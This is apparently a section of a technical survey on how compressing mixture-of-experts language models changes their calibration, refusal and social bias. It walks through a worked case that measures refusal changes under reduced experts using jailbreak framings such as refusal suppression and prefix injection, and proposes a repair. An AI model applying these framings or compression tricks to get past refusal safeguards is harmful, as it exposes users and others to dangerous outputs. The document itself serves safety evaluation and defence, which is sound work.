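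*Evaluating Expert Contributions in a MoE LLM for Quiz-Based Tasks* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Over 60% of the experts never ran on a quiz benchmark, and the paper infers that a developer could delete them for such tasks at no loss. For the questions in that benchmark, this is nearly true by definition, because an expert that never runs adds nothing to the output. (In a model that doesn't renormalize its gate weights, deleting the expert still raises the other weights slightly.) The result doesn't show whether the same experts could be deleted without loss on other questions.

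Language ability comes closest to being knowledge that only certain experts hold. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite an experiment on Qwen3-30B in which researchers switched off the experts that only one language used. This mainly damaged that language when the experts were in early and late layers, and had almost no effect when they were in middle layers. There seems to be no comparable evidence for facts. Such evidence would be answers that a model loses when one expert is removed but keeps when any other is removed. Because the neurons for a subject are spread over many experts, pruning is more likely to weaken a model's knowledge of many subjects than to erase a few entirely.

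### Confidence after compression

A copy that has lost knowledge is less dangerous if its confidence drops accordingly. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts *n* answers into groups *B_m* by the model's confidence, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

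Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and answers another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. A compressed copy answers 80 questions with 90% confidence and gets 62 right, and 20 with 60% confidence and gets 13 right. Both models have 75 correct answers, but the copy's ECE is 0.11 because its confidence is too high on most questions.

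As of December 2026, we had found no published measurements of expected calibration error (ECE) in a pruned or quantized MoE language model. Some may exist, but when relying on a compressed model's confidence, it is safer to assume that nobody has checked it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues provide the closest evidence, using three medical tests. The false-confidence test adds a randomly suggested answer to an exam question to see whether the model shows unwarranted certainty. The fake-question test asks nonsensical medical questions, which a model should recognize as invalid. The none-of-the-above test replaces the correct option with "None of the above". Scores on the fake-question and none-of-the-above tests often matched the original model's even with three quarters of the experts removed. The false-confidence score declined earlier and more gradually. On Qwen3, the false-confidence score with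 half the experts removed was 47.2% using EASY-EP and 20.7% using EAN, and random deletion brought it close to zero at every pruning ratio.

A lower false-confidence score could mean that suggestions change the copy's answers more easily, or that the copy has lost the knowledge needed to answer correctly. These tests also score only the chosen option, not its probability, so they can't show whether a copy's confidence matches its accuracy.

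Besides ordinary accuracy, Rasymas and Kvedaras reported a stricter measure that counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it a probability above 0.5. For their English-calibrated copies at 25% pruning, the stricter measure made almost no difference in English. In Lithuanian it lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 44.2%, so the model gave a quarter of its correct answers a probability of 0.5 or less. This lower confidence may be appropriate, since a model that is right only 59% of the time should be less sure. Without the probabilities of the wrong answers, we can't tell whether it was unsure enough.

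Older work on image classifiers suggests that the compression method matters. In *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression* (2023), expected calibration error differed between pruning methods, while quantizing from 32 bits down to 2 left it unchanged or improved it. Those models had no routers and did not generate text, so this is at most a reason to measure pruned and quantized copies separately.

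### Choosing and testing a calibration mix

1. Before compressing anything, the maker should list the behaviors that the copy has to keep, with a test and an acceptable loss for each. For a safety study, the list might include refusal, admitting ignorance, accurate summaries, tool use and every language in which the study will prompt the model.
2. Each behavior then needs its own share of the calibration text, including refusal. Whole conversations are better than prompts alone if the copy has to write: in the Hostinger data, answers made up only 8.7% of the tokens. Breadth seems to matter more than size. Salim and colleagues saw no consistent gain from enlarging a small general set, although scores that average over each expert's tokens still need enough text to reach the rare experts.
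3. A cheap check is possible before deleting anything. The maker runs sample text for each behavior through the original and computes what share of the router's selections goes to the experts marked for deletion. A behavior with a much larger share than the others needs more calibration text. In the Lithuanian study this share tracked the loss across calibration sets (a rank correlation of 0.72), but it didn't predict how large the loss would be for a given model.
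4. Test material should come from other sources than the calibration text. It is also worth leaving one subject and one language out of the mix on purpose and testing those too, since they give an idea of what happens to behaviors that nobody thought to list.
5. The copy should write its answers out, and someone should read a sample. Length, repetition and the language of the answer are easy to count automatically. A hallucination rate means little without the average length next to it, and for lightly pruned copies a person should check some of the model judges' verdicts.
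6. On multiple-choice tests, saving the probability of every option costs nothing extra and allows a comparison of ECE between the copy and the original.
7. If time allows, the maker should repeat the compression with a second draw of calibration text, and in any case report the worst result alongside the average. If the worst result is unacceptable and a better mix doesn't fix it, the remedy is to remove fewer experts.

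Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can't choose the calibration mix but can still run steps 4 to 6. If the model card doesn't name the calibration text, every behavior on the list counts as untested.

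## How to measure a change in refusal, with a worked case

Finding out whether a modified model refuses less requires testing it and the original on the same requests. Even then, a quick look at the two refusal rates can miss a real change or suggest one that isn't there. Potraghloo and colleagues ran such a test on models that use fewer experts per token and published enough counts to repeat most of the arithmetic by hand.

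Runtime expert reduction is attractive because the first cuts barely lower accuracy. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models kept 98.8% of their accuracy on average when run with about two thirds of their usual experts per token. At similar settings, four of the models generated text 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. Deeper cuts hurt long answers most. With two experts instead of eight, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 60.4% of its score on short knowledge questions but only 13.5% on math and code. None of the study's eleven main benchmarks tests refusal, so Potraghloo and colleagues tested refusal at the recommended two-thirds setting.

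### The procedure

1. The tester gives both models the same harmful requests and uses greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most likely next token.
2. Each request appears plainly and in several jailbreak framings.
3. Two automated judges label every response.
4. People who don't know which model wrote a response label the flips, meaning the prompts whose outcome changed, and a sample of the rest.
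5. The tester reruns the original model several times to see how many labels change by chance.
6. A paired test compares the flips in one direction with the flips in the other.
7. To claim that nothing changed, the tester needs an equivalence margin, chosen in advance: the largest change that is too small to matter.
8. The tester also measures over-refusal and accuracy on both models.

### Requests and framings

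Potraghloo and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, both public collections. They gave each request to the model in three forms: plain, with an instruction not to refuse (refusal suppression), and with a required opening for the answer (prefix injection). That makes 1,416 responses per model and setting, which take minutes to generate and judge on one graphics card. On some models they also tried a role play and a framing that places the harmful request among unrelated tasks.

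A framing is only useful if the original model refuses some requests and answers others. Qwen1.5-MoE answered 7.6% of the plain requests, 46.6% under refusal suppression and 79.9% under prefix injection. In an earlier round of the study, an older release of OLMoE already answered 93.3% under refusal suppression, leaving almost no room for an increase. The change can also depend on the framing. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's harmful compliance rate rose by 13.1 points in the role play but fell slightly under prefix injection.

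### Two judges

The simplest way to count refusals is to search for typical phrases, but this can be badly wrong. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) examines the effect of compressing the stored intermediate results that a model reuses while it writes. The share of responses with refusal keywords fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, but the refusal rate measured by a trained classifier barely changed. Compression had mainly changed the wording, so a keyword count alone would have wrongly suggested a safety problem.

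Trained judges also disagree, partly because they test for different things. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier checks whether a response is a clear instance of what the user asked for. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared both with one person's labels on 1,040 responses, 48 of which that person labeled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 and flagged 20 others, while the HarmBench classifier missed 21 and flagged 6 others. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), which used a different set of responses, the HarmBench classifier flagged 97% of those that most human raters called harmful. A judge's error rate on one set of responses is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another.

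*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports more pessimistic results. Measured against 6,642 human labels, several judges did little better than chance when the attack, model or topic differed from what they were built for. The researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, so their set contains few of the plain refusals that judges get right. Their warning still applies to compressed models, whose damaged output may be unlike anything the judge was trained on.

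Qwen3-30B-A3B with two of its eight experts shows the risk of relying on one classifier. Under refusal suppression, its rate of harmful responses rose by 24.8 points according to Llama Guard 3 but fell by 4.7 according to the HarmBench classifier. Of the 139 responses that Llama Guard 3 counted as newly harmful, 65 were mostly repeated phrases. Using Llama Guard 3 alone, without screening for repetition, would have made this look like a large loss of safety, although the model could hardly write.

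### Counting the flips

For Qwen1.5-MoE under refusal suppression, Llama Guard 3's labels give the following counts:

| | Harmful with 3 experts | Safe with 3 experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful with 4 experts** | 206 | 14 | 220 |
| **Safe with 4 experts** | 101 | 151 | 252 |
| **Total** | 307 | 165 | 472 |

The rate rose from 220 of 472 (46.6%) to 307 of 472 (65.0%). Call the number of flips to harmful *b* and the number of flips to safe *c*. The net change is

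$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{101-14}{472} = 18.4 \text{ points}$$

Flips can reveal a change that the totals don't show. On plain requests, Qwen1.5-MoE's rate was 7.6% both before and after the number of experts was reduced, but 14 responses had turned harmful and 14 others had turned safe. When the original model was rerun, only 4 turned harmful and 5 turned safe, so the reduction had changed which requests the model answered.

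### Human labels

Two annotators labelled 587 responses without knowing which condition produced them, and agreed on whether a response was harmful for 97.3% of them. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the first annotator's labels give a lower figure than the judge's.

Of the 101 flips to harmful, this annotator confirmed 59 and judged one to be a flip to safe. Of the 14 flips to safe, the annotator confirmed 6 and judged 2 to be flips to harmful. This gives a net change of 58 − 4 = 54 prompts towards harmful, or 11.4 points. The annotator also checked 20 of the 206 prompts that the judge had called harmful both times, and found one flip to harmful. Scaled up to all 206, that is about 10 prompts, or 2.2 points. A similar sample of 20 from the prompts labelled safe both times contained no flips. The total is 13.6 points, with a 95% interval of 9.5 to 19.1. The interval is wide because part of the total rests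 on a single pair of responses.

The gap between 13.6 and the judge's 18.4 comes from partial answers, in which the model goes along with the request but writes something vague or unusable. Llama Guard 3 classified at least 89% of these as harmful, and the model gave more of them with three experts. Counting partial answers as harmful raises the human figure to 17.0.

Judge errors usually work in the other direction. If a judge catches a share *a* of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, and both shares are the same for both models, a true change *D* appears as

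$$(a-f)\,D$$

With Llama Guard 3's overall figures on this model, 98.8% and 33.1%, a true change of 13.6 points would appear as about 8.9 points. It appeared as 18.4 points because wrongly flagged responses rose from 19.2% to 24.0% of all prompts. A judge's mistakes therefore may not cancel out, even when the same judge labels both models.

The evidence that DeepSeek-V2-Lite gives usable harmful answers more often is weak. The judge found 63 flips to harmful and 32 to safe, of which the first annotator confirmed 27 and 15. Counting only the confirmed flips, the rate of harmful answers rises by 2.5 points instead of 6.6, and the rise isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.088). If partial answers count, the rise is 4.7 points and significant. The annotators labelled no unflipped prompts for this model, so they may have missed some changes.

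### Noise between identical runs

Greedy decoding has no randomness in principle, but the same model can still give two different answers to the same prompt. Computers round each sum, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order depends on which requests the machine processes together. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an answer from Qwen3-8B changed at its 58th token when the prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. That test used vLLM 0.11.0, the same version Potraghloo and colleagues used.

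They reran each original model four times with the prompts in a different order. In the first rerun of Qwen1.5-MoE under refusal suppression, 9 responses turned harmful and 11 turned safe. Across all 84 comparisons (seven models, three framings, four reruns), up to 12.5% of the labels changed, but the net change never exceeded 2.75 points.

A single run of the original model can be a misleading baseline. All four reruns of DeepSeek-MoE-16B, one of two models added later, had rates 1.5 to 3.6 points lower than its first run. Using four of six experts lowered the rate by 0.6 points compared with that first run, but raised it by 1.2 points compared with the average of all five runs.

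### The paired test

The usual paired test for yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's. It ignores the prompts whose outcome stayed the same and asks whether the flips are lopsided. If running fewer experts had no systematic effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

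For Qwen1.5-MoE, this is the chance that 115 tosses come out 101 to 14 or more lopsided, which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. For the rerun, with 9 and 11 flips, *p* is 0.82. An approximation that works on a pocket calculator, described in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{87^2}{115} = 65.8$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The rerun gives 0.2. With few flips, the exact version is better.

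The flips also give an approximate margin of error. The standard error of the net change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

or 2.1 points here, for a 95% interval of about 14.3 to 22.6. Potraghloo and colleagues resampled the prompts instead and got 14.4 to 22.7.

Pairing matters more when the change is small. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate of harmful responses fell from 10.0% to 5.7% when it used six experts per token instead of eight, with 4 responses flipping to harmful and 24 to safe. The paired test gives *p* = 0.0002, while a test that treats the two sets of responses as unrelated samples gives about 0.015, because it includes the variation between prompts that pairing removes.

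Seven models in three framings make 21 tests, and at the 5% level about one would come out significant by chance alone. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Ten of the 21 changes remain significant after the correction, of which six are increases and four are decreases.

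### Showing that nothing changed

When a measured change isn't significant, the true change may be zero, or the test may be too small to detect it. The worked case therefore uses an equivalence margin of 3 points, slightly more than the largest net change between reruns. A change counts as equivalent to zero only if its whole 90% interval lies between −3 and +3 points.

Under refusal suppression, neither GPT-OSS-20B nor Ling-lite-1.5 changed significantly. GPT-OSS-20B had 9 flips to harmful and 12 to safe. The standard-error formula gives an interval from about −2.2 to +1.0 points, which is inside the margin. Ling-lite-1.5 had 42 flips to harmful and 38 to safe. Its net change is nearly as small, but its interval runs from about −2.3 to +4.0 points, so a rise of more than 3 points is still possible.

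The researchers chose the margin and the set of 21 tests after running the first two models. This is a weakness, but the increase on OLMoE and the decreases on Moonlight-16B and Qwen3-30B-A3B remain significant when only the five later models are included.

### All seven models

These are the changes in harmful compliance, in points, as labelled by Llama Guard 3, with each model running about two thirds of its usual experts:

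| Model | Experts | Renormalizes | Plain | Refusal suppression | Flips to harmful / safe | Prefix injection | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | no | 0.0 | +18.4 (from 46.6%) | 101 / 14 | +6.8 | −0.6 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | no | −0.6 | +9.5 (from 24.2%) | 56 / 11 | +5.3 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | no | +3.4 | +6.6 (from 43.6%) | 63 / 32 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | yes | +0.8 | +0.8 (from 41.7%) | 42 / 38 | +6.8 | −1.6 |
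| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | yes | −0.6 | −0.6 (from 6.6%) | 9 / 12 | 0.0 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 8 | yes | 0.0 | −4.2 (from 10.0%) | 4 / 24 | −3.6 | −1.8 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | yes | −4.9 | −5.3 (from 86.9%) | 11 / 36 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

The models differ by far more than chance would explain, so an average would not describe any of them. The loss of accuracy also doesn't predict the change in refusal. Qwen1.5-MoE lost the least accuracy on MMLU and had the largest rise in harmful compliance, while Qwen3-30B-A3B lost almost three times as much accuracy and became safer. When about half of the experts were left, harmful compliance rose by 36.0 points in OLMoE, 22.2 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 13.4 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

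Over-refusal tests would not have caught the problem either. With three experts, Qwen1.5-MoE refused 18.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 24.0%, which looks like an improvement. With six experts, OLMoE refused slightly more of both the harmless and harmful questions, even though it had become easier to jailbreak.

A 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE, released by its developer, served as a check on whether any loss of accuracy weakens refusal. It scored 1.5 points lower than the original on MMLU and 3.0 lower on grade-school math, which were larger drops than the 0.6 and 2.4 points for the version with three experts. But its harmful compliance rate fell by 8.5 points under refusal suppression and by 11.0 under prefix injection. A loss of accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more compliant with harmful requests, though this result from one checkpoint of one model doesn't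 show that quantization is safe in general.

### The role of renormalization

The three models with a significant rise under refusal suppression don't renormalize, so cutting experts also reduces their total routed weight. The two models added later, DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen2-57B, don't renormalize either, but their rates rose significantly only after deeper cuts. DeepSeek-MoE-16B's rate rose by 13.8 points with three of six experts, and Qwen2-57B's rose by 4.2 points with five of eight. Of the four models that renormalize, only Qwen3-30B-A3B rose significantly in this framing, and only with two of its eight experts, where its accuracy collapsed.

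The researchers then separated the loss of experts from the loss of weight. These are the changes under refusal suppression, in points:

| Intervention | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experts, lower total weight | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| All experts, total weight lowered to match | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
| Fewer experts, total weight restored | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
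| Usual number, but the last one replaced by the next in rank | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.3 |

Lost weight explains the rise on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and restoring it removes nearly all of the rise on OLMoE. On Qwen1.5-MoE, which experts run matters more than the lost weight. When Ling-lite-1.5 ran four of six experts, its rate rose by 0.8 points with renormalization and by 5.7 points without it. Renormalization therefore protects refusal to some extent, but under prefix injection Ling-lite-1.5's rate still rose by 6.8 points with renormalization on.

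The last row of the table is also relevant to quantization. It shows that replacing the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth throughout raised harmful compliance by 5.3 points. In Sakthivel and colleagues' experiments on OLMoE, swapping the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts had almost no effect on how well the model predicted text. Two experts can therefore be interchangeable for ordinary text and still differ in their effect on a refusal.

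Chen and colleagues recommended the two-thirds setting, and their formula for it renormalizes the remaining weights. DeepSeek-V2-Lite doesn't renormalize them by default, so their accuracy result for that model may come from a slightly different intervention than the one that weakened its refusal.

### Where the change arises

When Lasby and colleagues compared pruned and merged copies with the original model on coding questions, the differences accumulated over the course of each answer. But the first few words of a response largely decide whether the model will refuse. Of the 101 responses that turned harmful on Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the original's response at the first token. Pairs that kept the same label typically first differed at the tenth token, and two runs of the original typically first differed at the 36th.

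Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether the early difference causes the rise or is only a symptom of it. They used fewer experts to read the prompt and produce the first token, then let the original model write the rest. This reproduced 91% of the rise on Qwen1.5-MoE, 62% on OLMoE, and about half on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the DeepSeek result wasn't significant.

They then looked at the hidden state of the last prompt token, from which the model computes its first word. They ran 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests through the original model and subtracted the average hidden states at each layer ℓ:

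$$d_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

This difference is the refusal direction. With fewer experts, the hidden states of harmful requests moved along this direction toward the harmless side. They moved 17% of the distance between the two averages on Qwen1.5-MoE and 12% on OLMoE.

An experiment tested whether that shift causes the extra harmful answers by editing the hidden state while the reduced model produced the first token, then again letting the original model continue. The edit restored the state's original position along the refusal direction and changed nothing else. This cut the increase in harmful answers from 15.5 points to 0.4 on Qwen1.5-MoE and from 5.1 to 1.5 on OLMoE. Doing the same along random directions made little difference. In the reverse experiment, giving the original model only the shift raised its rate of harmful answers by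 15.5 points on Qwen1.5-MoE and 3.8 on OLMoE. The evidence is strong for Qwen1.5-MoE and less precise for OLMoE, where the edit's share of the effect could be anywhere from 27% to all of it.

The shift moved almost every refusal in the same direction. The refusals that flipped were the ones that had been least certain to begin with, and they had moved no further than the others. The researchers ranked the original Qwen1.5-MoE's refusals by the probability of their first token, and 70% of the bottom third turned harmful, compared with 13% of the top third.

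DeepSeek-MoE-16B doesn't fit this account. Its rate rose by 13.8 points with half of its experts, but fell by 6.6 points when the reduced model wrote only the first token. Something later in the response must matter in this model, but the researchers didn't identify it.

For most models, these findings support a screen that takes little compute. The tester runs each prompt once through both models and compares how likely each is to open with a typical refusal word. Across six models, two expert counts and two framings, harmful compliance rose by about 15 points for each one-unit drop in the average natural log of that probability. The screen predicted the direction of the change in 16 of the 17 cases where compliance changed by at least 2 points, and the exception was again DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Counting changed first tokens is much less useful. One intervention on DeepSeek-V2-Lite changed the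 first token for 57% of the prompts but made the model safer.

### Other ways to run fewer experts

Some methods vary the number of experts by token. Top-*p* routing adds experts in order of weight, highest first, until their combined weight reaches a set total. It raised harmful compliance under refusal suppression by 30.1 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, 11.2 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 8.9 on OLMoE, while using roughly the same average number of experts as before. Threshold skipping, which drops experts whose weight is small compared with the top expert's, caused no significant rise on any of the three models.

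The average doesn't show at which tokens each method skips experts. At the last prompt token, top-*p* routing kept 2.4 of Qwen1.5-MoE's four experts, and threshold skipping kept 3.4. The model predicts the first word of its answer from that token, so this difference probably explains much of the result.

The LExI method gives each layer its own fixed number of experts. In the researchers' version, Qwen1.5-MoE's rate rose by 16.1 points when they cut the experts' total work by a sixth, but by only 2.2 points, which isn't significant, when they cut it by half. A mild setting can therefore be worse than a drastic one, and passing a test at one setting is weak evidence that the model will pass at another.

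### Running all experts at the start

If the damage arises in the prompt and the first tokens, a server can use all experts there and save work afterwards. SafeStart, the researchers' repair, does this for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer. They tested it on the original 472 requests and then on 889 new ones, with the analysis fixed before they generated any responses. These are the changes in harmful compliance under refusal suppression, in points, and the gains in generation speed with eight requests at a time:

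| Model | Method | 472 requests | 889 new requests | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Fewer experts throughout | +18.4 | +21.4 | +15.8% |
| | SafeStart | −0.6 | +0.6 | +15.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Fewer experts throughout | +6.6 | +5.8 | +27.4% |
| | SafeStart | +0.6 | +2.6 | +23.4% |
| OLMoE | Fewer experts throughout | +9.5 | +10.3 | +16.0% |
| | SafeStart | +1.3 | +0.8 | +15.0% |

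On the new requests, the researchers tested only whether SafeStart was less than 3 points worse than the original. Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE passed. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed because its true rise could be as high as 4.4 points.

SafeStart loses little of the speedup because most tokens come after the eighth. It kept less when requests arrived at random times, as on a real server, with 60 to 65% of the speedup remaining on Qwen1.5-MoE at one to four requests per second. In the fixed-batch test, protecting 32 tokens instead of eight lowered the share kept to 77 to 82%. With about half of the experts after the eighth token, the three models ran 38 to 44% faster than the originals, and their harmful compliance rose by at most 0.6 points on the 472 requests. Accuracy recovered only partly. Qwen1.5-MoE solved 58.7% of grade-school math problems with all its experts, 50.6% with half of them throughout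 and 54.2% with SafeStart.

SafeStart fails when the model refuses or complies only after the protected tokens. Under prefix injection, Ling-lite-1.5's rate rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 without it. Protecting 32 tokens instead of eight cut the rise to 1.5, probably because the dictated opening had used up most of the eight. When the harmful request was hidden among other tasks, Qwen1.5-MoE's rate rose by 5.1 points with SafeStart and was almost unchanged without it, and protecting 32 tokens hardly helped. Nobody has tested SafeStart against prompts designed to get around it.

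The software handles single questions but not yet conversations, and it doesn't work with quantized experts or with experts spread over several cards. SafeStart also needs every expert in memory, so it can't restore refusal in a permanently pruned checkpoint. On busy servers, running fewer experts saves almost no time, so an operator can use the simpler remedy of running all of them.

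## Refusal and social bias in pruned, merged and quantized checkpoints

Almost nobody has measured what permanent compression does to refusal in MoE models. Lasby and colleagues released some of their compressed checkpoints, but their REAP paper reports no refusal test. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) mentions in its ethics statement that existing biases may persist after pruning, but does not mention that pruning might add biases or weaken refusal. There also seems to be no published refusal test of a widely downloaded pruned checkpoint. The evidence consists mainly of one workshop study on MoE models and a larger set of quantization studies on dense models, which use every weight for every token.

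### The workshop study

*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues, 2026) compares expert pruning and merging with quantization and with weight sparsity, which sets individual weights to zero, in two MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. It also varies the proportion of safety data.

Pruning and merging were highly sensitive to that proportion, and merging with HC-SMoE gave the least stable results overall. Quantization was generally steadier but still changed the models' behavior, and weight sparsity caused substantial shifts. Some heavily pruned copies looked less erratic on certain fairness benchmarks, but their answers to the same prompts had drifted further from the original model's.

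Only the study's abstract is available for these results, and it contains no figures, so the size of the "substantial" shifts is unknown. Potraghloo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that permanent compression degrades the safety of MoE models, but the abstract reports instability without showing that most of the shifts reduced safety.

The poor result for merging is plausible because HC-SMoE left Qwen3-30B-A3B barely able to write in Lasby and colleagues' tests. Newer merging methods have similar trouble. Rasymas and Kvedaras compared REAP with REAM, which keeps almost the same experts as REAP but averages the others into them instead of deleting them. With a quarter of the experts gone, the REAP copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 93.6% of the original's score on two writing tasks, while the REAM copy kept 62.5%. On one of the tasks, writing marketing emails, broken output such as invalid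 formatting or text that never ended accounted for about 90% or more of each significant loss across the compressed models. The tasks included no harmful requests, but automated safety judges can disagree widely about broken text, so a safety score for a merged copy means little until someone has checked that the copy writes coherent answers.

### Safety data in the calibration set

One-shot pruning and merging use no data except the calibration set, so the proportion of safety data presumably matters there. A share that seems reasonable could still be too small.

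A calibration set of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens contains about 2.1 million tokens. If refused harmful requests make up 5% of those tokens, at 100 tokens per conversation, the set includes roughly 1,050 refusals. An expert that is important for refusal but runs only on the last token of the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer would be selected about 9,400 times. In a layer that runs eight of 128 experts per token, the average expert would be selected about 131,000 times, so a frequency score would rank the refusal expert near the bottom. Its count would reach the average only if refusals filled about 70% of the set. REAP could still keep this expert if its outputs were large.

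This example shows why the same safety data could protect refusal under one pruning score but barely protect it under another, although refusal in a real model might not depend on an expert like this one.

The data mix also matters when developers retrain a pruned model. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from small dense models, which lowered the share of unsafe prompts they refused from 66–97% to 29–51%. The unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned copy on a mixture that included safety examples restored both rates. After retraining on a mixture without safety examples, the pruned copy refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, which would look like a large improvement in a test that measured only over-refusal.

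### Bias scores that improve as a model breaks

A fairness score can also improve because a model has stopped working properly. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) includes questions that the given text can't answer, such as which of two people, one old and one young, is forgetful. The right answer is "unknown", and choosing the person who fits the stereotype counts as bias. These are invented results for 100 such questions:

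| Copy | "Unknown" | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it | Difference | Stereotyped share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15% |
| Damaged copy | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 33% |

Because the damaged copy answers at random, a score based on the difference between the two kinds of wrong answer makes it look perfectly fair, while the share of stereotyped answers makes it look more than twice as biased as the original. Szentmiklossy and colleagues' heavily pruned copies may have seemed steadier for a similar reason, although the abstract doesn't identify the benchmarks.

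Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, used the stereotyped share on three dense models. They asked each of 12,148 BBQ questions five times and picked out those on which the original never gave the stereotyped answer. They then counted how many of these got at least one stereotyped answer after quantization:

| Model (dense) | New bias, 8 bits | New bias, 4 bits | New bias, 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 3 bits |
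|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Mistral's perplexity rose the least, but at 4 bits it developed the most new bias, so perplexity would have been a poor way to choose among these copies.

Counting new bias in this way exaggerates the damage, because a question that never got a stereotyped answer can only get worse. Questions on which the original had always given the stereotyped answer improved at 3 bits. But across all questions, the stereotyped share rose from 17.5% to 24.2% at 3 bits, and the share of "unknown" answers, which decline to guess, fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

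*Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen) tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same, because the changes cancelled out. Answers the original model was unsure of were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip, and 4-bit models changed four to six times as much as 8-bit ones. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, so an unchanged average can hide worse bias for one group. The abstract doesn't separate MoE from dense models. It also gives no flip rate for reruns of the same model, so some of the 21% may be noise.

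Other studies find no consistent direction in how compression changes social bias. *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* measured how well Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models predict sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and found that the effect of compression depended strongly on the model. In Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, whether bias seems to grow with compression depends on which judge scores the answers. Its more certain finding is that short tests miss stereotypes in open-ended advice. For example, one 1-bit copy told a user that studies show women have more developed emotional intelligence on average.

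### The case that quantization is nearly harmless

Dense models quantized to 8 bits seem to refuse about as often as their originals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 8-bit copies and found no significant change in the rate of harmful answers. The answer's label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, but in both directions.

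Some 4-bit formats look almost as safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six dense models of up to 7 billion parameters, using an AI judge to label refusals. Q4_K_M, a common llama.cpp format, changed no model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 percentage points. Kaya tried the same format on two models and found no significant change.

Prasad and Pal varied both precision and the randomness of the model's word choice in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026). Potraghloo and colleagues summarize the study as finding that quantization's effect was close to neutral for most models, and Kaya notes that some models refused more.

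Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 unsafe questions. The linguists judged 7.4% of the answers from the original Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, to be unsafe. For a copy quantized with QUIK, a 4-bit method that leaves the most sensitive weights unrounded, the figure was 7.8%.

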